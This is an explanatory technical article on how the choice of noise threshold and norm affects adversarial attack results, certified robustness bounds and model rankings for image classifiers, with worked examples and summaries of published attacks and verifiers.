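# How the Choice of Noise Threshold Changes Adversarial Attack Results and Verified Robustness Bounds

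## What a noise threshold is and what the reported figures mean

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel, and outputs a label such as "panda". In 2013 and 2014, researchers showed that very small, well-chosen changes to those numbers could make classifiers fail. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change, written δ, is called an adversarial perturbation. Tests of adversarial robustness measure how well a model withstands such changes. The tester chooses the largest change to allow, and this limit is the noise threshold, written ε. The word "noise" is slightly misleading because the attacker looks for the most damaging change within the limit rather than making a random one.

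The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that time. For each input number they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, and then moved every number by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

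δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method. With ε at 0.007, a change invisible to a human viewer made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces this case. Such a small change can alter the label because it affects every coordinate at once. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

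### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation has one component for each number in the image, so its size depends on the rule used to combine them, called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any number, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts the numbers that changed.

A reported threshold such as ε = 0.5 doesn't define a test unless the norm is also given, because the norm determines which perturbations are allowed. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If these values range from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts every one by 8/255 (about 0.031), the perturbation has size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1. If the attacker instead shifts a single value by 0.5, the size is 0.5 in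 all three norms. Of these two perturbations, a threshold of 8/255 in ℓ∞ allows only the first, and a threshold of 0.5 in ℓ2 allows only the second.

Interpreting a threshold requires knowing the scale of the input as well as the norm. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, gives its ℓ2 threshold for CIFAR-10 as both 255 and 1. These are equivalent, because 255 applies to pixel values from 0 to 255 and 1 applies to values from 0 to 1. Many models also rescale their inputs further, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) specifies that its ε applies to the image after that preprocessing. In the panda example, Goodfellow and his co-authors explained 0.007 as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's own conversion to real numbers. On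 a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004, so 0.007 would be nearly two steps.

### Is there an error within ε, and how far away is the nearest one?

For a single input x with correct label y, and a classifier f, the minimal distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces an error:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

If the model gets the unaltered input wrong, r(x) is zero. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs with r(x) > ε, as defined in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy on clean inputs. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which falls as ε increases. Some papers, such as *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020), plot the error instead, so their curves rise.

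A tester can measure robustness in two ways. The first is to check whether any error lies within a fixed distance ε of an input. This gives a yes or no for each input and a percentage over the test set, which is meaningful only together with its ε. Accuracy at 8/255 is a figure of this kind. The second is to find the distance from each input to its nearest error, which does not require choosing an ε. A mean or median perturbation size summarizes these distances.

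Knowing r(x) for every test input is more informative than knowing robust accuracy at a single ε, because the distances determine robust accuracy at every ε, while a single percentage doesn't determine the distances. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that a binary search can narrow down r(x) using yes-or-no answers at a series of thresholds.

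For some simple models, r(x) is easy to compute exactly. Chen and colleagues show this for a single decision tree, where each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space. To find r(x), one computes the distance from x to each box with a wrong label and takes the smallest. For neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and output zero otherwise, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore use attacks to find upper bounds on r(x) and verifiers to find lower bounds.

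### What an attack and a verifier establish

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the model's label. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign step many times with a small step size and moves the perturbation back to the boundary whenever it leaves the permitted region. If the label changes, the attacker has an input that the model gets wrong, which anyone can check by running the model on it. This proves that r(x) is at most the size of the perturbation found.

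A failed attack does not prove that every attack at the same threshold would fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one of their own networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network kept 95.6% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 random starting points. Accuracy fell as the search became more thorough, although the network and threshold stayed the same. These percentages are attack accuracies, and the network's robust accuracy may be lower than all three.

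Running the same attack for longer does not always find more errors. Doldo and colleagues found that projected gradient descent with a fixed step size often starts cycling through the same points. The attack can then be stopped safely because it would only repeat itself, but an error may still exist elsewhere within ε. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes an MNIST model that seemed to resist gradient-based attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that use no gradients.

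Both methods described so far are fixed-threshold attacks. The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by ε, so a success at 0.1 doesn't show whether 0.01 would have been enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation and return a distance for each input. Scionis and colleagues use these distances to draw an empirical robustness curve, counting at each ε how many inputs have a distance above it.

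A verifier instead tries to prove that no error exists within ε. The set of outputs that a network can produce from all permitted perturbations has a complicated shape, so *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) encloses it in a larger but simpler set. The method replaces the bent response of each ReLU unit with a triangle that contains it, then bounds how far the correct label's score can fall relative to each other label's score anywhere in the larger set. If these bounds keep the correct label ahead of every other label, no permitted perturbation can change the classification, and r(x) exceeds ε.

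If another class can score higher than the predicted class, the result is "unknown", because the point where this happens may lie in the region that the triangles added, which no real input can reach. An "unknown" result therefore doesn't show whether an error exists. Exact verifiers avoid the added region, but they also leave inputs undecided when they run out of time. A verifier can prove that a prediction will not change even when the prediction is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only inputs that are both verified and correctly classified.

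### The two chains of bounds

For one model, one set of inputs, one norm, one input scale and one ε, these facts give

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

and for each single input

certified radius ≤ r(x) ≤ size of the attack's perturbation

where the certified radius is the largest distance within which the verifier has proved that no error exists.

Suppose the nearest error to an image is at distance r(x) = 0.020, a verifier can prove correctness up to 0.012, and the nearest error the best available attack can find is at 0.025. The verifier succeeds at ε = 0.010, and the attack succeeds at ε = 0.030. At both ε = 0.015 and ε = 0.022, the attack fails and the verifier returns "unknown", although the model is safe at 0.015 and an error exists within 0.022. The gap between certified accuracy and attack accuracy is the share of inputs left undecided in this way. The gap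 may reflect a weak attack or a weak verifier, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

### Two meanings of "verified upper bound"

The phrase "verified upper bound" can be confusing because papers put upper bounds on different things. In work on provable defences it usually means verified error, which is one minus certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter proved that no attack within ℓ∞ 0.1 could push the test error of one of their MNIST networks above 5.8%. About six months later, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) lowered that figure to 3.1% and reported 36.4% for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255. Because these are upper bounds, the error rate an attacker can actually cause may be lower.

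In papers that measure distances, "upper bound" means an upper bound on r(x) that comes from an attack. Chen and colleagues use the term this way. The bound is "verified" only in the sense that someone has run the model on the altered input and seen it fail.

Verified error stays the same or rises as the noise threshold ε increases, because a proof at a larger threshold also covers every smaller one. The distance from a minimum-norm attack does not depend on ε, since the attack has no threshold. The distance from a fixed-threshold attack tends to grow with ε, because such attacks often change the input by the full amount allowed. A low verified error is a strong guarantee of robustness, while a small attack distance shows that the model is easy to fool.

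### The customary thresholds and their origin

A few values recur so often that they serve as defaults. On input values from 0 to 1 they are:

| Data set | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 and 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve of them gave results for only one threshold, which is a problem if the robustness curves of two models cross. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary threshold values.

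The earliest thresholds came with reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of its input, which for an 8-bit image means less than 1/255 of the range. For MNIST they used an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.25, because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and a reader can still make out the digit after a change of that size. Neither argument leads to the values in the table. The 8-bit format explains why some thresholds are fractions of 255, but not why the limit should be two steps or eight. Goodfellow and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, but they applied it to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not correspond to a tenth of the pixel range.

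Mądry and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, but their main text does not derive either number from that aim. Wong, Kolter and their co-authors reported their proofs at the smaller thresholds of 0.1 and 2/255. Published figures for attacks and proofs so often refer to different tests partly because the two kinds of work use different thresholds.

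Wong and colleagues chose ℓ2 thresholds so that the permitted region would have about the same volume as the ℓ∞ region. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) applies the same conversion, ε₂ = √(n/π) · ε∞, where n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, it converts ℓ∞ thresholds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 into ℓ2 thresholds of 0.245, 0.491 and 0.981. The customary ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 is close to the value converted from 4/255, which may be a coincidence, but it is only about half the value converted from 8/255, the ℓ∞ threshold usually reported beside it. However, the ℓ2 threshold that Wong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, 36/255, fits n = 1,024, the number of pixels, rather than the 3,072 colour values that the network receives.

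The ℓ1 value is even more arbitrary. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1 and 4/255 in ℓ∞. Later in 2019, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, used 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞, and gave no reason in the main text. Later papers kept similar values. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) uses 12, 0.5 and 0.031, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues still list 12, 0.5 and 8/255 as the reference values for AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks.

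Early ImageNet work had no single default threshold. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% under the fast gradient sign method for ℓ∞ thresholds from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Scionis and colleagues adopt the present thresholds of 4/255, 3.0 and 40 for comparison, as another set of AutoAttack reference values, and do not derive them.

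## What mathematics says about changing the threshold

Robust accuracy at ε counts only the inputs with r(x) > ε, so the robustness curve never rises as ε increases. Between two thresholds, it falls by exactly the share of inputs whose distances lie between them, so it is steep where many distances lie close to ε.

The robustness curve is one minus the cumulative distribution function of r(x). *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed studying this curve because any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. No formula converts robust accuracy at 4/255 into robust accuracy at 8/255. Two models can have the same score at 4/255 and very different scores at 8/255, depending on how many of their distances lie between the two thresholds.

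### Two models and five inputs

Suppose a tester runs two models on the same five images and knows every minimal distance. In units of 1/255, model A has distances 1, 3, 9, 10 and 11, and model B has 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7. Their robust accuracies are:

| ε (units of 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
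| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 4/255, B is far more robust than A, scoring 100% to A's 60%. At 8/255, A still scores 60% but B falls to 0%, so two testers using these thresholds would correctly reach opposite conclusions. A's score stays the same because none of its distances lie between the two thresholds, while B's score falls because all of its distances do.

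As ε increases, a lead can reverse only if the leading model loses more accuracy than its lead, since the other model's accuracy cannot rise. B leads by 40 points at 4/255, so A can overtake only after B has fallen by more than 40. A model that leads by 30 points at one threshold and loses only 10 by a larger one is still ahead. A two-point lead on a steep part of the curve may disappear with a slight change in ε.

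### Scores that average over thresholds

One way to avoid choosing a single ε is to measure the area under the curve. An input with distance r(x) counts as robust at every threshold below r(x), so the area up to a limit T is an average of distances, with each distance above T counted as T:

area up to T = mean of min(r(x), T)

When the range ends at 8, A's area is (1 + 3 + 8 + 8 + 8)/5 = 5.6 and B's is 6.0. When it ends at 12, A's area is 6.8 and B's is still 6.0. A overtakes B when the range ends at about 8.7, so the tester's choice of range can determine which one scores higher.

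*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) makes this choice explicit. Its score caps each certified radius at a chosen maximum, averages the capped radii, and divides the average by that maximum. If we used the exact distances above instead of certified radii, B would score higher at a maximum of 8 (0.75 to 0.70), and A would at a maximum of 12 (0.57 to 0.50).

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by area without naming a threshold. Their upper limit is the largest distance that their attacks found for any model on any test image. Every model's accuracy is zero at that limit, so each area equals the model's mean distance. The area gives equal weight to all thresholds up to the limit, including any too large to be of interest. Scionis and colleagues caution that it does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations.

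A useless model can also score well on a mean with no upper limit. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on every picture of a cat, and no perturbation can change its answer. Its minimal distance is infinite for cats and zero for everything else, so its mean distance is infinite.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved a similar result for certified radii. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from the votes. The number of copies limits how large a radius the method can prove, so it plays the part of T. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem, one that always gives the same answer and one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly:

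| Noisy copies per input | Same answer always | 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice, although neither changes. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always ranks higher. Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the average certified radius for randomized smoothing.

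### Rankings that reverse at chosen thresholds

The curves in the five-input example cross once, but Risse and colleagues proved that two curves can cross any finite number of times. For any two finite sets of positive thresholds with no member in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every threshold in the first set and the second classifier has the lower error at every threshold in the second set.

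The proof needs only labelled points on a line. Suppose we want the first classifier to be more robust at ε = 2 and 6, and the second at ε = 4 and 8. Each classifier labels points 0 to the left of a single cut and 1 to the right. The cut is at −8 for the first classifier and at 8 for the second.

Now place two points with label 0 at −11 and two more at −15. They lie 3 and 7 away from the first cut. Place one point with label 1 at 9 and two at 13, which lie 1 and 5 away from the second cut. Both classifiers label all seven points correctly. Every point is at least 17 away from the cut on the other side, so no perturbation of size 8 or less can carry it there. Each group of points therefore affects only one classifier, and the two error curves can be shaped independently:

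| Errors among seven points | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second classifier | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each new pair of points turns a lead of one error into a deficit of one. We can handle a longer list of thresholds by adding more pairs, alternating between the two sides.

The theorem shows what is possible but not how often it happens, although Risse and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues both found crossings among trained networks. Frequent reversals require small leads, because the leading network must lose accuracy at each reversal and cannot regain it as the threshold grows. With 20 thresholds at which the winner alternates, this construction gives leads of one point in 39, or about 2.6 percentage points. No construction could make all 20 leads larger than about twice that.

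### The exact distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b and answers according to its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary between the classes, it has to cancel the whole score, so |w·δ| must be at least |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

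The perturbation must therefore have a size of at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some perturbation always attains this minimum, so for every correctly classified input

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

The best perturbation depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, where q = 1, the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount, against the sign of its weight. This is the fast gradient sign method, an optimal attack on a linear model. In ℓ2, where q = 2, the attacker moves in the direction of w or directly against it. In ℓ1, where q = ∞, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, and these limits can make the true distance larger.

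The formula describes the worst direction, and random noise of the same size is far less harmful. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case noise grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of coordinates. They trained a linear model to tell the digits 4 and 5 apart, using images scaled to length 1. The smallest change that altered the label had a mean ℓ2 length of 0.08, but random noise of length 0.97 altered the label only about 1% of the time. Accuracy under random noise of size ε is therefore not a good estimate of robust accuracy at ε.

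### Why the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve

In the formula, the input appears only in the numerator and the norm only in the denominator. For w = (3, 4), an input with a score of 12 is 12/7 ≈ 1.71 from the boundary in ℓ∞, 12/5 = 2.4 in ℓ2 and 12/4 = 3 in ℓ1. An input with a score of 24 is twice as far away in all three norms. Changing from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies every distance by 1.4, which stretches the robustness curve horizontally without otherwise changing its shape.

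The robustness curves of two linear classifiers can still cross in one norm and not in another, because each classifier has its own stretching factor. Risse and colleagues give an example in a diagram. A smaller example has two points, (4, 2) and (10, 2), both labeled positive. The first classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate, and the second uses the sign of the sum of both coordinates.

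| | ℓ∞ distances | ℓ2 distances |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, w = (1, 0) | 4 and 10 | 4 and 10 |
| Second classifier, w = (1, 1) | 3 and 6 | 4.24 and 8.49 |

In ℓ∞, the first classifier does at least as well as the second at every threshold. In ℓ2, the second classifier's distances grow by a factor of √2, while the first's stay the same. The second then leads 100% to 50% at ε = 4.1, but the first leads 50% to 0% at ε = 9.

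For curved boundaries, the norm can also change the shape of the curve of error against threshold. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The error jumps from zero to 100% at a single threshold in ℓ2, but it rises in several steps in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because the points aren't all equally far from the parabola in those norms. A neural network's error curve in one norm therefore doesn't determine its curve in another.

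### Converting a threshold from one norm to another

For any perturbation with n coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂

For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, √n is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about three and a half times the customary ℓ2 threshold of 0.5. A robustness proof in one norm carries over to another only if the region it covers contains the other region entirely. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a proof must therefore cover an ℓ2 radius of 1.739 to guarantee robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 0.4347 at ℓ∞ 2/255.

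Applying the inequalities to the customary CIFAR-10 thresholds gives:

| Proof obtained at | Guaranteed in ℓ∞ | Guaranteed in ℓ2 | Guaranteed in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

A proof at any one of these thresholds gives a guarantee that falls well short of the other two, and this loss matters in practice. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) converts an earlier ℓ1 guarantee with radius 4 into an ℓ2 radius of only 0.072, about half of the 0.141 that it uses for its own ℓ2 proofs.

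Successful attacks are easier to convert, because the tester has the perturbation and can measure it in every norm. If an ℓ2 attack finds an error with a perturbation of length 0.4 that changes no coordinate by more than 0.02, the same perturbation also counts as a success at an ℓ∞ threshold of 8/255.

The result of a failed attack at one threshold cannot be converted into a result at another. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), which studies attacks that alter training images, converts an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 into an ℓ2 limit of 3.48 and reports that ℓ2 attacks with that limit are often less successful than the ℓ∞ attacks. But the ℓ2 region contains the entire ℓ∞ region, so the best possible ℓ2 attack is at least as strong, and the weaker results must come from how the attacks search.

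Fawzi and colleagues objected to using the √n conversion to compare norms, because it makes the ℓ2 region vastly larger than the ℓ∞ region. They preferred regions of equal volume, for which the ℓ2 threshold is about 0.48 · √n times the ℓ∞ threshold. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ threshold of 8/255 then corresponds to an ℓ2 threshold of 0.84. The simpler rule of Wong and colleagues gives 0.98, and they describe their rule as an overestimate within a constant factor.

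The region with radius 0.98 has more than 10²⁰⁰ times the volume of the region with radius 0.84, because volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius. A proof for one region also doesn't carry over to a different region of equal volume, since neither contains the other.

### How image resolution enters

Because of the factor √n, the relation between norms depends on image size. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 3/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.65 on a CIFAR-10 image, but up to about 4.6 on a 224 × 224 colour image. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) rounds the second figure to 5 and uses it as the ℓ2 threshold alongside an ℓ∞ threshold of 3/255.

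The linear formula shows how distances would change if resolution made no difference to the classifier. If each pixel becomes a k × k block of copies and the new classifier averages over each block, it gives the same answers as before. Its ℓ∞ distances stay the same, its ℓ2 distances grow by a factor of k, and its ℓ1 distances by a factor of k².

When images grow from 32 to 224 pixels a side, k is 7, so the usual CIFAR-10 thresholds of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1 would become 3.5 and 588. The usual ImageNet thresholds are 3.0 and 40. The ℓ2 values roughly match, but at this image size the ImageNet ℓ1 threshold allows only about a fifteenth of the average change per coordinate that the CIFAR-10 threshold allows. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) avoids this mismatch by stating its ℓ1 limit as an average per coordinate, so the stated limit does not depend on resolution.

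Trained networks do not behave like the averaging classifier. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled the same pictures to sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 and trained models at each size. They measured the mean squared change per coordinate needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the images. For the most robust model at each size, this figure fell from the smallest images to the largest by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on ResynthDB, where the classes are AI image generators. They concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution rises.

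That conclusion depends partly on the measure. The ℓ2 length is √n times the root-mean-square change per coordinate, and n grew by a factor of 39. For the most robust food classifier, a ResNet50 network trained on adversarial examples, the required ℓ2 length rose about 2.6-fold, whereas the averaging classifier's would have risen 6.25-fold. The ResNet50 network therefore became less robust per coordinate but more robust at any fixed ℓ2 threshold. On ResynthDB, the required ℓ2 length for a MobileNet network with the same kind of training fell to about a third, so that network became less robust by both measures.

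An earlier theoretical result also suggested that vulnerability increases with resolution. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √n in many standard networks before training, when their weights are still random. For small perturbations, the gradient replaces w in the linear formula, so the estimated ℓ∞ distance at a given score margin shrinks as 1/√n.

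### What carries over between thresholds

If two tests use the same norm and input scale, some results at one threshold also hold at another. A proof of robustness at 8/255 also holds at 2/255, and an attack that succeeds at 2/255 also succeeds at 8/255. These inferences don't work in reverse, because an input that is safe within 2/255 may have an error at 5/255, and an input with an error at 8/255 may have none within 2/255.

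Certified accuracy at one threshold is therefore also a lower bound on robust accuracy at every smaller threshold, and attack accuracy is also an upper bound at every larger one. If a model has a certified accuracy of 30% at 8/255 and an attack accuracy of 55% at 2/255, its robust accuracy lies between 30% and 55% at every threshold from 2/255 to 8/255.

An attack's results may not follow this pattern. A method that always moves by the full ε can find an error at 2/255 but miss it at 8/255 by moving too far. The tester should then count the input as broken at both thresholds.

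We can sometimes use the same bounds to rank two models tested at different thresholds. Suppose one model has a certified accuracy of 40% at 8/255, and another has an attack accuracy of 35% at 4/255 on the same images. At every threshold from 4/255 to 8/255, the first model's robust accuracy is at least 40% and the second's is at most 35%, so the first is more robust throughout that range. This ranking may not hold outside the range, because the second model may be more robust below 4/255 and the first may lose all its accuracy above 8/255.

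The argument works because the proof is at the larger threshold and the attack is at the smaller one. If instead the certified accuracy is 40% at 4/255 and the attack accuracy is 35% at 8/255, nothing follows for thresholds from 4/255 up to, but not including, 8/255. The first model may lose accuracy just above 4/255, and the second may keep high accuracy until just below 8/255.

Attack accuracies measured at different thresholds cannot establish which of two models is more robust, because each is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose one model keeps 60% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and another keeps 50% at 4/255. The first scored higher on a harder test, but a stronger attack might reduce its accuracy to 20%. Certified accuracies cannot establish a ranking either, because they are lower bounds, and a low one may mean only that the verifier is weak.

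Even complete curves from attacks have this limitation. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve under a subset of attacks that takes little compute already lies below an established defence's curve under the full set. Running the remaining attacks can only lower the new defence's curve, so it would stay below. An attack from outside the set could still lower the established defence's curve and reverse the order. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains only gradient-based attacks, which do not reliably test defences that obscure their gradients.

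## Attack experiments that vary the threshold

Changing ε in an attack experiment changes which perturbations the attacker may use, and so the robust accuracy the tester is trying to measure. In most attacks it also changes the search, because ε determines where the attack starts or how far it moves at each step. A curve of accuracy under attack against ε therefore reflects both the model's robustness and how well the attack works at each threshold.

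### Where ε enters the standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, so the perturbation can't leave the permitted region and needs no projection. The attack still has to clip the altered image to valid pixel values. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 can rise only to 1, and a black pixel can't get any darker. In images with many black or white pixels, such as handwritten digits, the average change can be well below ε.

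Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the usual version, which Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, describe, the attack first adds a random number between −ε and ε to each coordinate. Doldo and colleagues start from the unaltered image instead. Each step then computes the gradient at the current point and updates the perturbation:

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x + δ, y)))

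Here α is the step size and P is the projection. In ℓ∞, P clips each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. In ℓ2, the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and P shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. The attack then clips the result to valid pixel values. Testers choose α separately from ε, although many set it to a fraction of ε.

Auto-PGD, a later version, adjusts the step size automatically, so the tester sets only ε and the number of steps. The first step has size 2ε, enough to cross the permitted region. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if progress has stalled and continues from the best point found so far. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous move.

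### Why a step size can fail at another threshold

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran one of their PGD tests with ε = 0.031 and 20 steps of 0.00155. The steps add up to exactly 0.031, so a perturbation coordinate that starts at zero reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Each step in the opposite direction leaves it another two steps short.

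Suppose a tester raises ε to 64/255, or about 0.251, and keeps the same 20 steps. Starting from the unaltered image, the attack can move each coordinate by at most 0.031, about an eighth of the new limit. Accuracy would be the same at 0.251 as at 0.031, and the flat curve would result from the attack's settings rather than the model. A random start would spread the starting points over the larger region, but the attack could still move each coordinate by at most 0.031 from there.

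A step can also be too long. If α is 2/255 and ε is 1/255, every step with a nonzero gradient moves a coordinate to one end of its range, so the attack only tries the values +ε and −ε and can't find an error that requires values in between. Less extreme step sizes cause a milder form of the same problem, which explains the cycling that Doldo and colleagues observed. The gradient points towards a target on or beyond the boundary of the permitted region, but the step overshoots it and the next step goes back, so the attack alternates between two points on either side of the most damaging one.

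Setting α to a fraction of ε keeps the step size proportional to the threshold, but testers use different fractions. Mahmood and colleagues used ε/20 in the test above, while Doldo and colleagues used ε/4 in a test at 4/255 on an undefended ImageNet model. With ε/4, half of the successful attacks needed three steps or fewer. But undefended models are easy to attack, and on defended models some images take thousands of steps.

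### A sweep of thresholds and step sizes

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies both ε and the step size in attacks on a network-intrusion detector. The detector labels each connection as benign or malicious using 76 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. The attacks add the same perturbation to every connection so that malicious ones pass as benign.

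In tests of a new attack proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the ℓ2 threshold was raised from 0.04 to 0.15 and the results were averaged over 150 runs. At 0.04, every attack tested made the detector miss about 20% of malicious connections. At 0.09, the two strongest attacks made it miss 72%, and its overall accuracy had fallen from about 93% to 73%. The new attack caused more missed connections than its closest rival between these thresholds and again above 0.09, but the two were about level at 0.04 and at 0.09, so a test at only one of those values would have shown little difference between them.

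In this sweep, every attack took steps of the full ε. Zhang and colleagues then tried steps of ε/5, ε/10 and ε/20, and a schedule that shrank from ε/5 to ε/20 over 30 iterations. The closest competing attack worked best with ε/10, and an older universal attack worked best with the shrinking schedule. The new attack did about equally well with ε and ε/5. It remained the strongest when each attack used its best setting, but the full-ε steps had made both other attacks look weaker than they were. All of these step sizes scale with ε, so the experiment doesn't measure how much weaker an attack gets when its step size stays fixed as the threshold changes.

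### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

Minimum-norm attacks avoid the choice of ε by making the size of the perturbation part of the search. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_y(x + δ) − max Z_i(x + δ), −κ)

where Z_y is the model's raw score for the correct label and the inner maximum runs over all other labels i. The first term favours small perturbations, and the second favours errors. If the weight c is too small, the attack keeps δ small and never causes an error. If c is too large, it causes an error with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore runs repeatedly with different values of c. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, it writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w.

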